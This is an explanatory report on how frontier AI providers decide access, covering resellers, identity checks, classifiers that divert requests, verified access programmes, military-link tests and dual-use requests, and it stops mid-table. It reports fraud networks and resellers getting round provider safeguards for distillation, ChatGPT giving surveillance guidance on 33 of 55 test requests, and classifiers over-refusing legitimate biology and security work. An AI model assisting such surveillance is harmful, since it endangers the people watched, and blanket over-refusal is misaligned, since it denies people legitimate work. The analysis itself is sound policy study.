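# Who decides access to frontier AI: company judgements on military links, dual use and distillation, and how companies consult government

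## How providers grant and refuse access to AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most people who use one never have a copy of it, because it runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company operates. A user sends a request, called a prompt, over the internet and receives an answer. A company that runs a model and sells or grants access to it is a provider. Two of the leading providers are the American companies Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish some of their models as files that anyone can download, and they cannot then refuse anyone access to those models.

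A provider that keeps control of its model can turn a customer away, offer a weaker model, decline one kind of request or close an account. Most of these access decisions are routine, such as responding to an unpaid bill or spam. A smaller number resemble government decisions about weapons and sensitive technology. The provider has to judge whether a customer has ties to a foreign military, whether a request could help an attacker as readily as a defender, or whether an account is copying the model by training another one on its answers. It makes these judgements under private contracts, and how well it can make them depends primarily on how much it knows about the customer.

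### Routes of access

The simplest way to get access to a model is through a subscription. A person opens an account on the provider's website or app, pays monthly and chats with the model there. Because the provider runs the whole service, it has the account details, payment record and conversations. Anthropic, for example, routinely keeps the inputs and outputs from its consumer plans.

Businesses more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer receives a key, a secret string of characters that identifies its account, and its software attaches the key to every prompt. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build Claude into products for its own users. Anthropic then knows which firm holds the key but may know nothing about the people using the firm's product. Some business customers have also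 had "zero data retention", under which nobody stores their prompts or answers. Anthropic has ended this as the normal arrangement for its strongest models. Its help page on those models, *Covered Models*, sets a minimum of 30 days' storage because some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Eligible organisations can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud.

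A customer can also rent the model from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that on such platforms it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. A provider's visibility depends on the contract, which can change. In June 2026, customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, could use the new Claude Fable 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November that had reversed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, now keeps the material for up to 30 days and carries out any human review itself. The model's provider receives none of it, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. AWS also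 offers a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, which is billed through Amazon too, but on which Anthropic processes the data outside Amazon's systems. Whether Anthropic receives a customer's prompts and outputs therefore depends on which AWS product the customer uses, even when the model is the same.

Amazon does much of the checking on Bedrock. A new customer for Anthropic's models fills in a form describing the intended use and giving a website address, or, for a student, a personal project page. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so it is more a declaration than a check. Scrutiny comes later under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, with automated systems that look for violations. Amazon may also email the account holder with questions and suspend a customer who does not reply.

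Resellers are the furthest removed from the provider. Some are legitimate, such as the partner firms that AWS lets resell Bedrock, which includes models from OpenAI, Mistral and others. Anthropic permits resale of its own services only with its express approval. There is also a large unofficial trade. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services in the published code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of them. These services sell access through their own keys, so the provider sees only the reseller as a customer and cannot tell who wrote each prompt.

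Buyers, too, may not know which model they are using. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a buyer's software sends its prompts) at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to prepared questions with the answers of known models, so some buyers were probably paying for one model and getting another. The researchers do not treat buying from such a service as misconduct in itself, since official access can be expensive or unavailable in a researcher's country. Other customers of the same resellers want to copy the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from companies copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

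### One laboratory, three questions

Suppose a university laboratory in a foreign country where the provider sells access wants to use a frontier model. Its eight researchers look for security flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. The provider's website rejects the university's payment card, so the researchers buy credit from a local reseller, which forwards their prompts under its own API key. The university's aerospace department, in another building, has a contract with the national defence ministry. The laboratory saves the model's answers, hoping to train its own small model that can run inside a waterworks with no internet connection.

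None of this is outlandish, and it raises all three judgements at once.

The provider has to decide whether the customer is military-linked, meaning that it has ties to armed forces or the defence industry through ownership, an official listing, contracts, staff or legal duty. Which ties should count is disputed. If a university has an aerospace contract, for example, that might count against the whole university or only against the department that signed it.

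What is the customer asking for? Here the provider looks at the request, and the laboratory's requests concern ways of breaking into industrial equipment.

Providers deciding whether to grant access need to consider what the customer will do with the model's answers, because the same reply about a faulty controller can go into a repair notice or a training set.

Military links, dual use and distillation raise separate questions, and changing one fact about the laboratory can resolve one concern while leaving another. Without the aerospace contract, the laboratory's prompts would be just as sensitive. If it asked only for help with the English in a grant application, the dual-use concern would disappear but the concern about military links would remain. If it discarded the answers, nobody could accuse it of copying the model, but it could still have learned how to stop a pump. The three questions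 also depend on different evidence. Ties to a military appear in company registers, contracts and staff pages, outside the provider's own systems. The text of a request partly shows how sensitive it is. Copying usually appears only as a pattern over thousands of exchanges, and in this case the reseller has mixed the laboratory's exchanges with everybody else's.

*Distillation* is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is standard, and Anthropic notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when the provider of the copied model has forbidden it. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to build competing products, including competing AI models. The laboratory and the provider could disagree in good faith about whether a pump-inspection tool for waterworks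 competes with Claude. The label "distillation attack" became common after February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of large-scale copying.

*Dual use* means able to serve both peaceful and harmful or military ends. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guidance lists penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), vulnerability research and malware analysis as examples. A manufacturer needs a working demonstration of a flaw in its pump controller to fix the flaw, and an intruder needs the same demonstration to exploit it. Because the two may send the provider identically worded requests, OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

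*Export control* is law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign places or persons. Advanced computer chips are the familiar example in AI. Providers set their own access policies, but they must follow export control law whatever they think of a customer. Anthropic makes its customers responsible for part of this compliance by barring them from providing access to persons, countries or uses where US or other applicable law prohibits it. In June 2026 the US government applied export control to AI models themselves, with an order that took Claude Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Claude Mythos 5 offline.

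### Means of control

Location is the least precise basis on which providers refuse access. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that use its services from an unsupported country or offer access from one. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and since *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) it has also refused companies more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A regional ban does not affect the laboratory, because it is in a supported country.

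Providers may also check customers' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that the company may ask an individual for a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and an organisation for those plus its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI sometimes makes similar requests and, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, grants no exceptions. These documents establish the holder's name but are poor evidence of who pays for their research. Since Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges as ID, a personal check does not tie the holder to a university either. In February 2026 Anthropic reported stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the categories that fraudsters most often exploited. An honest university security laboratory falls into two of these categories,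 but it would face the checks only if it bought access directly. If it bought through a reseller, the provider would check the reseller's identity instead.

Safeguards on the request itself do cover the laboratory, because they examine the prompt rather than the name on the account. Providers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check traffic for signs of dangerous use, and often send suspect requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as they might once have done. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 redirects certain cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests this way. When the biology classifier flags a request, Anthropic switches the user to Claude Opus 5, a capable model that would be less help to someone trying to make a poison. OpenAI did much the same in early 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, diverting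 suspicious cyber traffic to GPT-5.2. It admitted that the monitor would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Providers have built verified access programmes for customers whose ordinary work looks dangerous, giving checked users capabilities that the general public does not get. Anthropic's clearest example is Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, are available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, of which Red permits more. Applicants go through business verification and then OpenAI's own eligibility review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide confines approved customers to internal security work and forbids them to pass third-party requests through the programme. Even a reseller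 with Daybreak approval therefore could not extend it to the laboratory without breaching its contract, and the researchers would have to apply in their own name.

Finally, Anthropic may suspend a customer without a court ruling when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users has broken its policies. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. If the reseller's account is banned, the laboratory and the reseller's other customers all lose access at once, possibly because of something only one of them did.

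### Wrongful refusal and the missed case

A provider can turn away or remove a customer it should have served (a wrongful refusal), or admit a customer or request it should have refused (a missed case). A provider that tightens its rules to reduce missed cases will generally produce more wrongful refusals if its evidence stays the same, but better evidence can reduce both errors.

A wrongful refusal mainly harms the customer, and then anyone who depended on the customer's work. For example, a laboratory loses weeks of work, or a waterworks keeps a faulty controller for longer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models. The provider loses some fees and goodwill, but this loss is small for a company with many customers.

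Customers may have to reapply for access even when they lost it through the provider's error. In August 2026 OpenAI told some individual Daybreak Blue users that it had removed their access while correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and invited the users it had emailed to reapply, but did not promise approval. At the time, users who were denied Daybreak verification could not retry or appeal.

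Anthropic hears appeals against bans. It received 398,000 in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, a little over a tenth of the number of appeals. That fraction doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each one, and an honest user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing. But if Anthropic's own reviewers are right, wrongful removals number at least in the tens of thousands. The laboratory would not appear in these figures, because Anthropic requires a banned user to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the laboratory has no account.

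Missed cases harm third parties. If an intruder gets the pump-controller exploit by posing as a researcher, the town suffers the damage without having had a say in the decision. Anthropic says it accepts that its biology safeguards get in the way of some legitimate work because misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic". Missed cases are also harder to count than wrongful refusals. A customer who is wrongly refused can complain at once, but a successful impostor keeps quiet, so the provider may learn of the mistake only after the damage is done, if at all.

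Distillation differs in that much of the loss falls on the provider. If it fails to notice that a customer is copying its model, a rival gains in months what the provider spent years and a great deal of money developing. Anthropic argues that the public loses too, since a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That may well be right, but the provider is still judging a case in which it stands to lose, and it has a commercial reason to refuse access that is unrelated to safety.

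## What makes an institution military-linked

AI providers have no agreed definition of a military-linked customer. Companies and governments use five tests: whether the institution appears on a government list, who owns it, whether it has contracts with an army, whether it shares staff or laboratories with one, and whether the law can force it to help the state. These tests often give conflicting results. The university in the pump example counts as military-linked under the contracts test because of its aerospace department, but it may well pass the other four.

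Most of the disputes concern China. Since 2007 its government has promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for involving civilian companies and universities in work for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A Chinese defence supplier may therefore be a young software company, or a university better known for training teachers.

### Government lists

The cheapest test is to look the customer up. Three US lists matter most.

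| List | Keeper | Test for adding a name | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department, with other departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may come to do so | Exporters need a licence for whatever the entry specifies, often everything under US export rules |
| Military End-User List | Commerce Department, with other departments | The party belongs to the armed forces, police or intelligence services of certain countries, or its work supports military uses | Exporters need a licence for a set of sensitive items, such as some computers, sensors and navigation equipment |
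| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Defense Department (the Pentagon) | The company operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and either has ties to Chinese military bodies or contributes to the defence industry through military-civil fusion | The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security cannot contract with it, and it loses access to some Energy Department money |

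The Entity List and the Military End-User List bind exporters, while the section 1260H list mainly limits what the government may buy. From 2027, Pentagon contractors also may not supply certain products that include a listed company's goods or services, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The 1260H restrictions do not forbid a private company from selling to a listed firm, so a provider that turns a customer away because it is on that list is applying its own policy.

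A provider can check a customer's name against a government list in seconds, and a match gives it a public reason to refuse. But the lists omit firms that no official has examined. The US Commerce Department does not treat its Military End-User List as complete, so exporters have to judge unlisted customers themselves.

### Listings in court

A provider that uses a Pentagon list to identify military-linked institutions depends on the evidence behind the list, and several companies have challenged that evidence in court.

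Xiaomi, the smartphone maker, won an early case. The Pentagon listed it in January 2021 under an older law, when a presidential order barred Americans from investing in listed companies. The Pentagon's evidence was mostly that Xiaomi had invested in 5G and AI and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May.

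The 1260H definition is broader, and Congress widened it again in 2024. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has been fighting its listing under that definition. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., rejected the Pentagon's theory that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned the company. The judge still upheld the listing because, according to the law firm White & Case, DJI's part in military-civil fusion was a separate and sufficient basis for it.

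A central issue in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was what counts as contributing to military-civil fusion. A company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" if it knowingly receives Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes started by China's military-industrial planners. The Pentagon's public evidence was that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and cash subsidies. According to a Chinese news article, there were 1,636 such centres. DJI argued that the article did not show it had received the benefits. The court let the Pentagon infer that it had, noting that the threshold for evidence in such a review "is not high".

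DJI also argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan held the same status and made products with military applications, yet the Pentagon had not listed them. The D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had considered those companies and decided to leave them off. That is a reasonable answer from a court reviewing an agency, but it does not help a provider that wants to treat similar customers alike.

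DJI won on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that the company contributes to China's defence industry, but it had redacted its whole explanation. The judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for that conclusion, according to the trade publication DroneLife, and sent the issue back to the lower court, which may now examine the classified record. DJI remains on the list while the case continues. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed it again and gave new reasons, including its selection as a "Single Champion", a Chinese government title for manufacturers that lead a narrow market.

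Four days after its DJI ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. The court held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. DJI had lost on the same constitutional right, but only because it argued that the listing shut it out of its trade, which was hard for a market leader to show. Hesai won by arguing that the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts.

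The Pentagon had objected that advance notice would give companies time to hide their ties, such as by moving assets into new firms. The D.C. Circuit saw no sign of that danger with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion. But Hesai won on procedural grounds. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部*, noted that the judges left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon follows the proper steps.

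WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, had more success against its listing. On 7 August 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing it, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

China's state-run *Global Times* has used these cases to attack the lists as a whole. *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing highlights necessity* (Chu, 2026) reported a Chinese expert's view that the measures are unilateral and arbitrary and that companies should fight them in court. The rulings support part of this complaint, since the Pentagon listed some companies on poor evidence and gave them no chance to answer. They do not show that the companies have no military ties, because no judge had to decide that. A 1260H listing is a good reason for a provider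 to investigate a customer further, but a weaker basis for reaching a conclusion without investigating.

### Ownership

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on any list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule would extend export restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. It would count owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and some sanctions lists, but not those on the 1260H list.

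The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after trade talks with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS treats an unlisted subsidiary as legally distinct from its parent, but the law firm Blank Rome says exporters should still check for signs that goods will end up with the parent. Selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company would probably break the law even now, according to Kharon, which sells data for export and sanctions checks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked the extension to efforts to secure a wider deal with China. A subsidiary's legal status next year therefore depends partly on trade negotiations unrelated to its military ties.

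Anthropic's September 2025 rule bars companies majority-owned from unsupported regions, whether they make missiles or video games, and does not rely on a list. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these firms to share data or work with intelligence services, and that applications they build with Claude could serve a hostile military. Its commercial reason was that they could use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American and allied companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited the *Financial Times* as saying that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

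An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That suggests protecting sales was not the main motive, although keeping a rival from catching up may be worth more than the lost revenue.

Before the rule, Chinese companies had reached Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that companies were using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get around American controls. A majority-ownership rule blocks the simplest version of this workaround, but a parent company can still reduce its stake or have someone else hold the shares. Companies can also get access through unofficial resellers.

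How ownership is calculated matters. Suppose a company in Shenzhen is on the Entity List and owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore. The holding company owns 40% of a Singapore software firm that wants a Claude account, and the Shenzhen company owns another 10% of the firm directly.

Under the Affiliates Rule, the holding company counts as restricted because the Shenzhen company owns at least half of it. The holding company's 40% stake in the software firm therefore counts in full, and adding the Shenzhen company's direct 10% gives exactly 50%, which meets the rule's threshold. If the rule were in force, exporters would need a licence to supply the software firm. An investor working out the Shenzhen company's share of the profits would instead take 60% of the 40% stake, which is 24%, and add the direct 10% to get 34%. Kharon shows how the rule differs from this method with similar examples.

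Anthropic's threshold is *more than* 50%, so the software firm falls just short of it on the same count and far short on the investor's count. Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to count ownership through a chain of companies. But it presents majority ownership as one example of control from an unsupported region, so Anthropic could still refuse the firm.

If the Shenzhen company cut its stake in the holding company to 49%, the holding company would no longer count as restricted, even if the Shenzhen company still picked its directors. The software firm's restricted ownership under the Affiliates Rule would then fall from 50% to 10%. BIS would treat a large minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checking, but the stake alone would not trigger the licence requirement. If the Shenzhen company were taken off the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would no longer cover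 the software firm, but the firm's status under Anthropic's rule would not change.

Ownership rules identify captive subsidiaries well, but they show much less about what a company does. A privately owned firm, for example, can be a major arms supplier.

### Military contracts

A contract is better evidence of military work than a share register, because it shows that the military paid for something. The most detailed public study of such contracts in Chinese AI is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found candidates by keyword, then used a second set of keywords and, separately, an OpenAI model to identify which notices concerned AI. A person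 decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by self-reported ownership. Most of the top winners were still state-owned defence groups and research institutions with long military ties. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. But 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, has sold the PLA's missile force a complete combat drone. The great majority of these companies and research institutions were under no US sanctions, so a provider that checked only US sanctions lists would have missed them.

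Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 14 had only a "medium" or "low" rating in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties, and eight did not appear in it. East China Normal University, rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

These contracts were mostly small. Among the notices that gave a value, contracts averaged about $747,000 for state-owned companies and $161,000 for research institutions. If a single contract of that size makes a whole university military-linked, the category will include many people who have had no contact with the military. A sensible contracts test needs a minimum size, a time limit and some consideration of the work's purpose, and providers have not published any of these.

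The data also have large gaps. They include no classified contracts and lack some notices from early 2023. McFaul and colleagues did not classify the more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. Chinese corporate structures are opaque, and they expect that many of the companies reporting no state ownership have indirect or hidden ties to the state. An institution's absence from the data is therefore weak evidence that it does no military work.

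### Shared staff and laboratories

A university with no military contracts may still have professors who work in a military laboratory. Joint appointments, shared buildings and co-authored papers can reveal these ties. Papers are especially useful because authors normally list their employers.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, based on a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). According to the full story, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of them. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases.

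Researchers in a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could run inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that sorts social media posts. Anthropic cited its existing sales restrictions and its monitoring for violations in response.

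However, "more than 80 papers" is not a count of military users of American models. Reuters' examples include a paper on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, and the story does not name an American model as the source of the smaller model. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also observes that most of the research on public security uses seems to involve copying Chinese models.

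Even an author's printed affiliation can be hard to interpret. Reuters described the unit behind the GPT-3.5 paper as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung, writing about what appears to be the same paper, thought the unit might belong to the PLA's Rocket Force because of its number. Several of his endnotes also seem to be swapped, and the one for the Claude example leads to a paper about attacks on image-reading AI in military command systems. These problems do not invalidate the main finding, but a provider should check a citation before closing an account because of it.

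The larger gap is that a paper can name the model without identifying the account used to reach it. The researchers may have bought credit from a reseller, borrowed a login from a colleague abroad or downloaded a collection of answers that somebody else had published. Neither Reuters nor Cheung traced any output to an account, so their work does not show which of the provider's checks failed, or whether the provider ever dealt with the researchers. The evidence is also old. Cheung puts one to two years between an experiment and its publication, so these papers mostly describe the models of 2023 and 2024 and cannot show whether Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule has worked.

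The CSET data suggest that civilian institutions win military work, but that state-owned companies still win the most valuable contracts and newcomers still face barriers. This is a more limited change than Cheung describes, who argues that military-civil fusion "dissolves the boundary" between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment. McFaul and colleagues want controls that leave room for harmless collaboration, which makes sense only if one can still tell some civilian institutions from military ones.

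### A legal duty to assist the state

Anthropic's case for its ownership rule relies on legal compulsion, and some people take that reasoning further and treat every Chinese firm as military-linked. The argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services.
2. In practice a company cannot refuse.
3. A company's access to a frontier model would give those services, and through them the military, something useful.
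4. If the state could force a company to help the military, the company already counts as military-linked.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, though Chinese officials deny that this obliges companies to spy abroad. A duty to help with intelligence work is narrower than a duty to supply the army, so the law supports the opening premise but does not make every company a defence contractor.

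The claim that Chinese companies cannot refuse government demands is the strongest part of the argument. Critics point out that the United States can also compel companies to hand over data, sometimes in secret, and nobody concludes that every American firm is military-linked. But American companies can resist, as Apple did in 2016 when it publicly fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the Ministry of State Security. The critics' comparison does show that a legal power to compel is not enough to make the case, which depends on whether courts and publicity give a company a realistic way to refuse.

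Whether the access would be useful depends on the customer. A restaurant chain that translates its menus with Claude produces nothing that an intelligence service wants. The service might borrow the restaurant's account, but the papers in the Reuters review suggest that military researchers were already obtaining American models' outputs by more direct means.

The last premise is wrong because it treats something the state could do to a company as something the company has done. China Electronics Technology Group and a chain of tea shops are both subject to Chinese law, so a test based on that can't tell the defence supplier from the tea shops. In American law, section 1260H requires the Pentagon to justify each listing separately, which would be unnecessary if being Chinese were enough. The premise would also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of Volkswagen and Nissan, which have to obey the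 same laws.

A provider can still refuse all Chinese-controlled companies because it cannot predict which of them the state will approach. This is a coherent precaution, especially for the most dangerous capabilities, but it is a judgement about China's legal system. A provider that calls it a finding of military links falsely implies, to the refused customer and everyone else, that it has evidence of those links.

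### Three hard cases

The US government has often listed parts of a research organisation separately. It added the Shenyang Institute of Automation to the Entity List in 2022 and an optics institute in Changchun in 2025, both part of the much larger Chinese Academy of Sciences. If a civilian university had one defence laboratory, a provider following this approach would refuse the laboratory but admit the history department. American universities have sometimes judged the institution as a whole instead. After a congressional report on defence ties, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

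The better choice depends on whether the provider can prevent the laboratory from gaining access. There is little reason to refuse a department that has its own account, named users and no staff who also work in the laboratory. A campus-wide licence does not provide this separation. The pump researchers cannot meet these conditions through a reseller's account, but they probably could if they applied directly, since the aerospace department is in another building and presumably has different staff.

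A Singapore subsidiary is harder to classify because the rules differ. Suppose a Chinese games publisher owns all of a Singapore studio, and neither company is on a list or has ever sold anything to an army. Anthropic refuses the studio because of its owner. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the studio, whether or not the rule was in force, because the owner is unlisted. If Commerce then put the publisher on the Entity List, the studio would remain legally distinct while the rule is suspended, but exporters would have to watch for goods passing to the publisher. If the suspension ended in January 2027, exporters would need a licence to supply the studio with anything that requires a licence when sent to the publisher, even though the studio's own work had not changed.

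The last case is a graduate of a listed university who studied materials science, moved to Canada and now works for a hospital. The listing covers the university, not its graduates. She has no military contracts and no longer shares a laboratory with anyone who does. Only the legal duty could count against her, if she is a Chinese citizen, and it would apply whatever she had studied. Refusing her on that ground would amount to refusing her for her nationality, which Anthropic's ownership rule does not do, since it applies to companies and organisations.

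The answer could reasonably change if she still held a post in her old laboratory, had a scholarship that obliged her to return to a defence employer, or was publishing with former colleagues on missile materials. A provider could learn her nationality from her passport, but none of these facts.

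## When a request is dual use

After admitting a customer, a provider still has to decide which of the customer's requests to answer. A hospital with no military ties may ask how a virus evades the immune system, and a missile engineer may ask for help with a flight simulation that looks like a student's homework. People call such requests dual use, but the term can refer to the knowledge a user wants, the user's purpose, or what somebody eventually does with the answer. A provider can usually tell from the prompt what knowledge the user wants, but it has to infer the purpose and may never learn the final use.

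### Knowledge, purpose and final use

Knowledge is dual use if it helps with both peaceful and harmful work. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could use the same finding, regardless of who first asked for it.

The purpose of a dual-use request depends on the person making it, who may lie about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to seek German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. The manager claimed the customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic concluded that the operation was buying for Russian government and defence customers, although it could not confirm this for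 every order.

A user can also give a provider an honest but false account of what their work is for, because they don't know how it will finally be used. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers in an effort to produce biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### Control lists and provider policies

In export control law, "dual use" is a classification of goods, software and technology. Officials list each item by its technical description, and an exporter checks whether its product matches an entry. The destination and the recipient can affect whether the exporter needs a licence, but neither changes whether the item is listed. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, includes botulinum toxin on its list. Several countries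 pursued the toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use it in tiny doses to treat migraine.

Providers apply the term "dual use" to kinds of activity. An earlier version of Anthropic's cybersecurity rules separated "prohibited use", which is almost always malicious, from "high risk dual use", which has legitimate defensive applications. Writing ransomware counted as prohibited use, and exploiting a vulnerability counted as dual use. A provider drawing this line is estimating who usually makes such a request and how much damage the worst requesters could do.

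A request can therefore be dual use in one sense and not in the other. US export rules generally do not cover information already public, such as a published genome, yet Anthropic treats virology as a dual-use field and restricts its strongest public model's answers on the subject. The Moscow manager's case is the reverse. European export controls blocked direct supply of some of the goods, but the requests to Claude were for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic admits that each request seemed mundane.

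### Screening and human review

The provider's classifiers screen each request first. Anthropic has written rules for what its biology classifier should allow and what it should stop, which the company calls a constitution, and it trains the classifier on data prepared from these rules. The company deliberately sets a safety margin, so the classifier also stops some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless.

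When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifier's margin was so wide that it stopped almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut these transfers by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical tasks, but it still passes on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

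The 85% figure does not measure how often the classifier is wrong. If the old classifier had diverted 1,000 requests, the new one would divert about 150, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those came from honest researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges a similar problem, "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work, but gives no figure for it.

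Screening also misses some surveillance requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT, which gave substantive guidance on 33. One asked for the technical specifications of a hidden audio network in an apartment. Hussain chose the requests to show what the chatbot could produce, so 33 in 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Some requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, also resembled ordinary engineering tasks that a provider might reasonably help with.

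Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is better for an honest user than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. But a dishonest user also gets the weaker model's help, which is a lot when that model is Opus 5.

Human reviewers can look beyond the flagged exchange. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a virology grant application. Its staff then noticed that the work would take place at a military research institute, so they investigated the account's connections, which a classifier reading one exchange could not have done.

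### Verified access programmes

Providers can also relax the screening for customers they have checked. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from certain classifiers after its staff had examined each organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. It has since turned this into a standing scheme for cybersecurity, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

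| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
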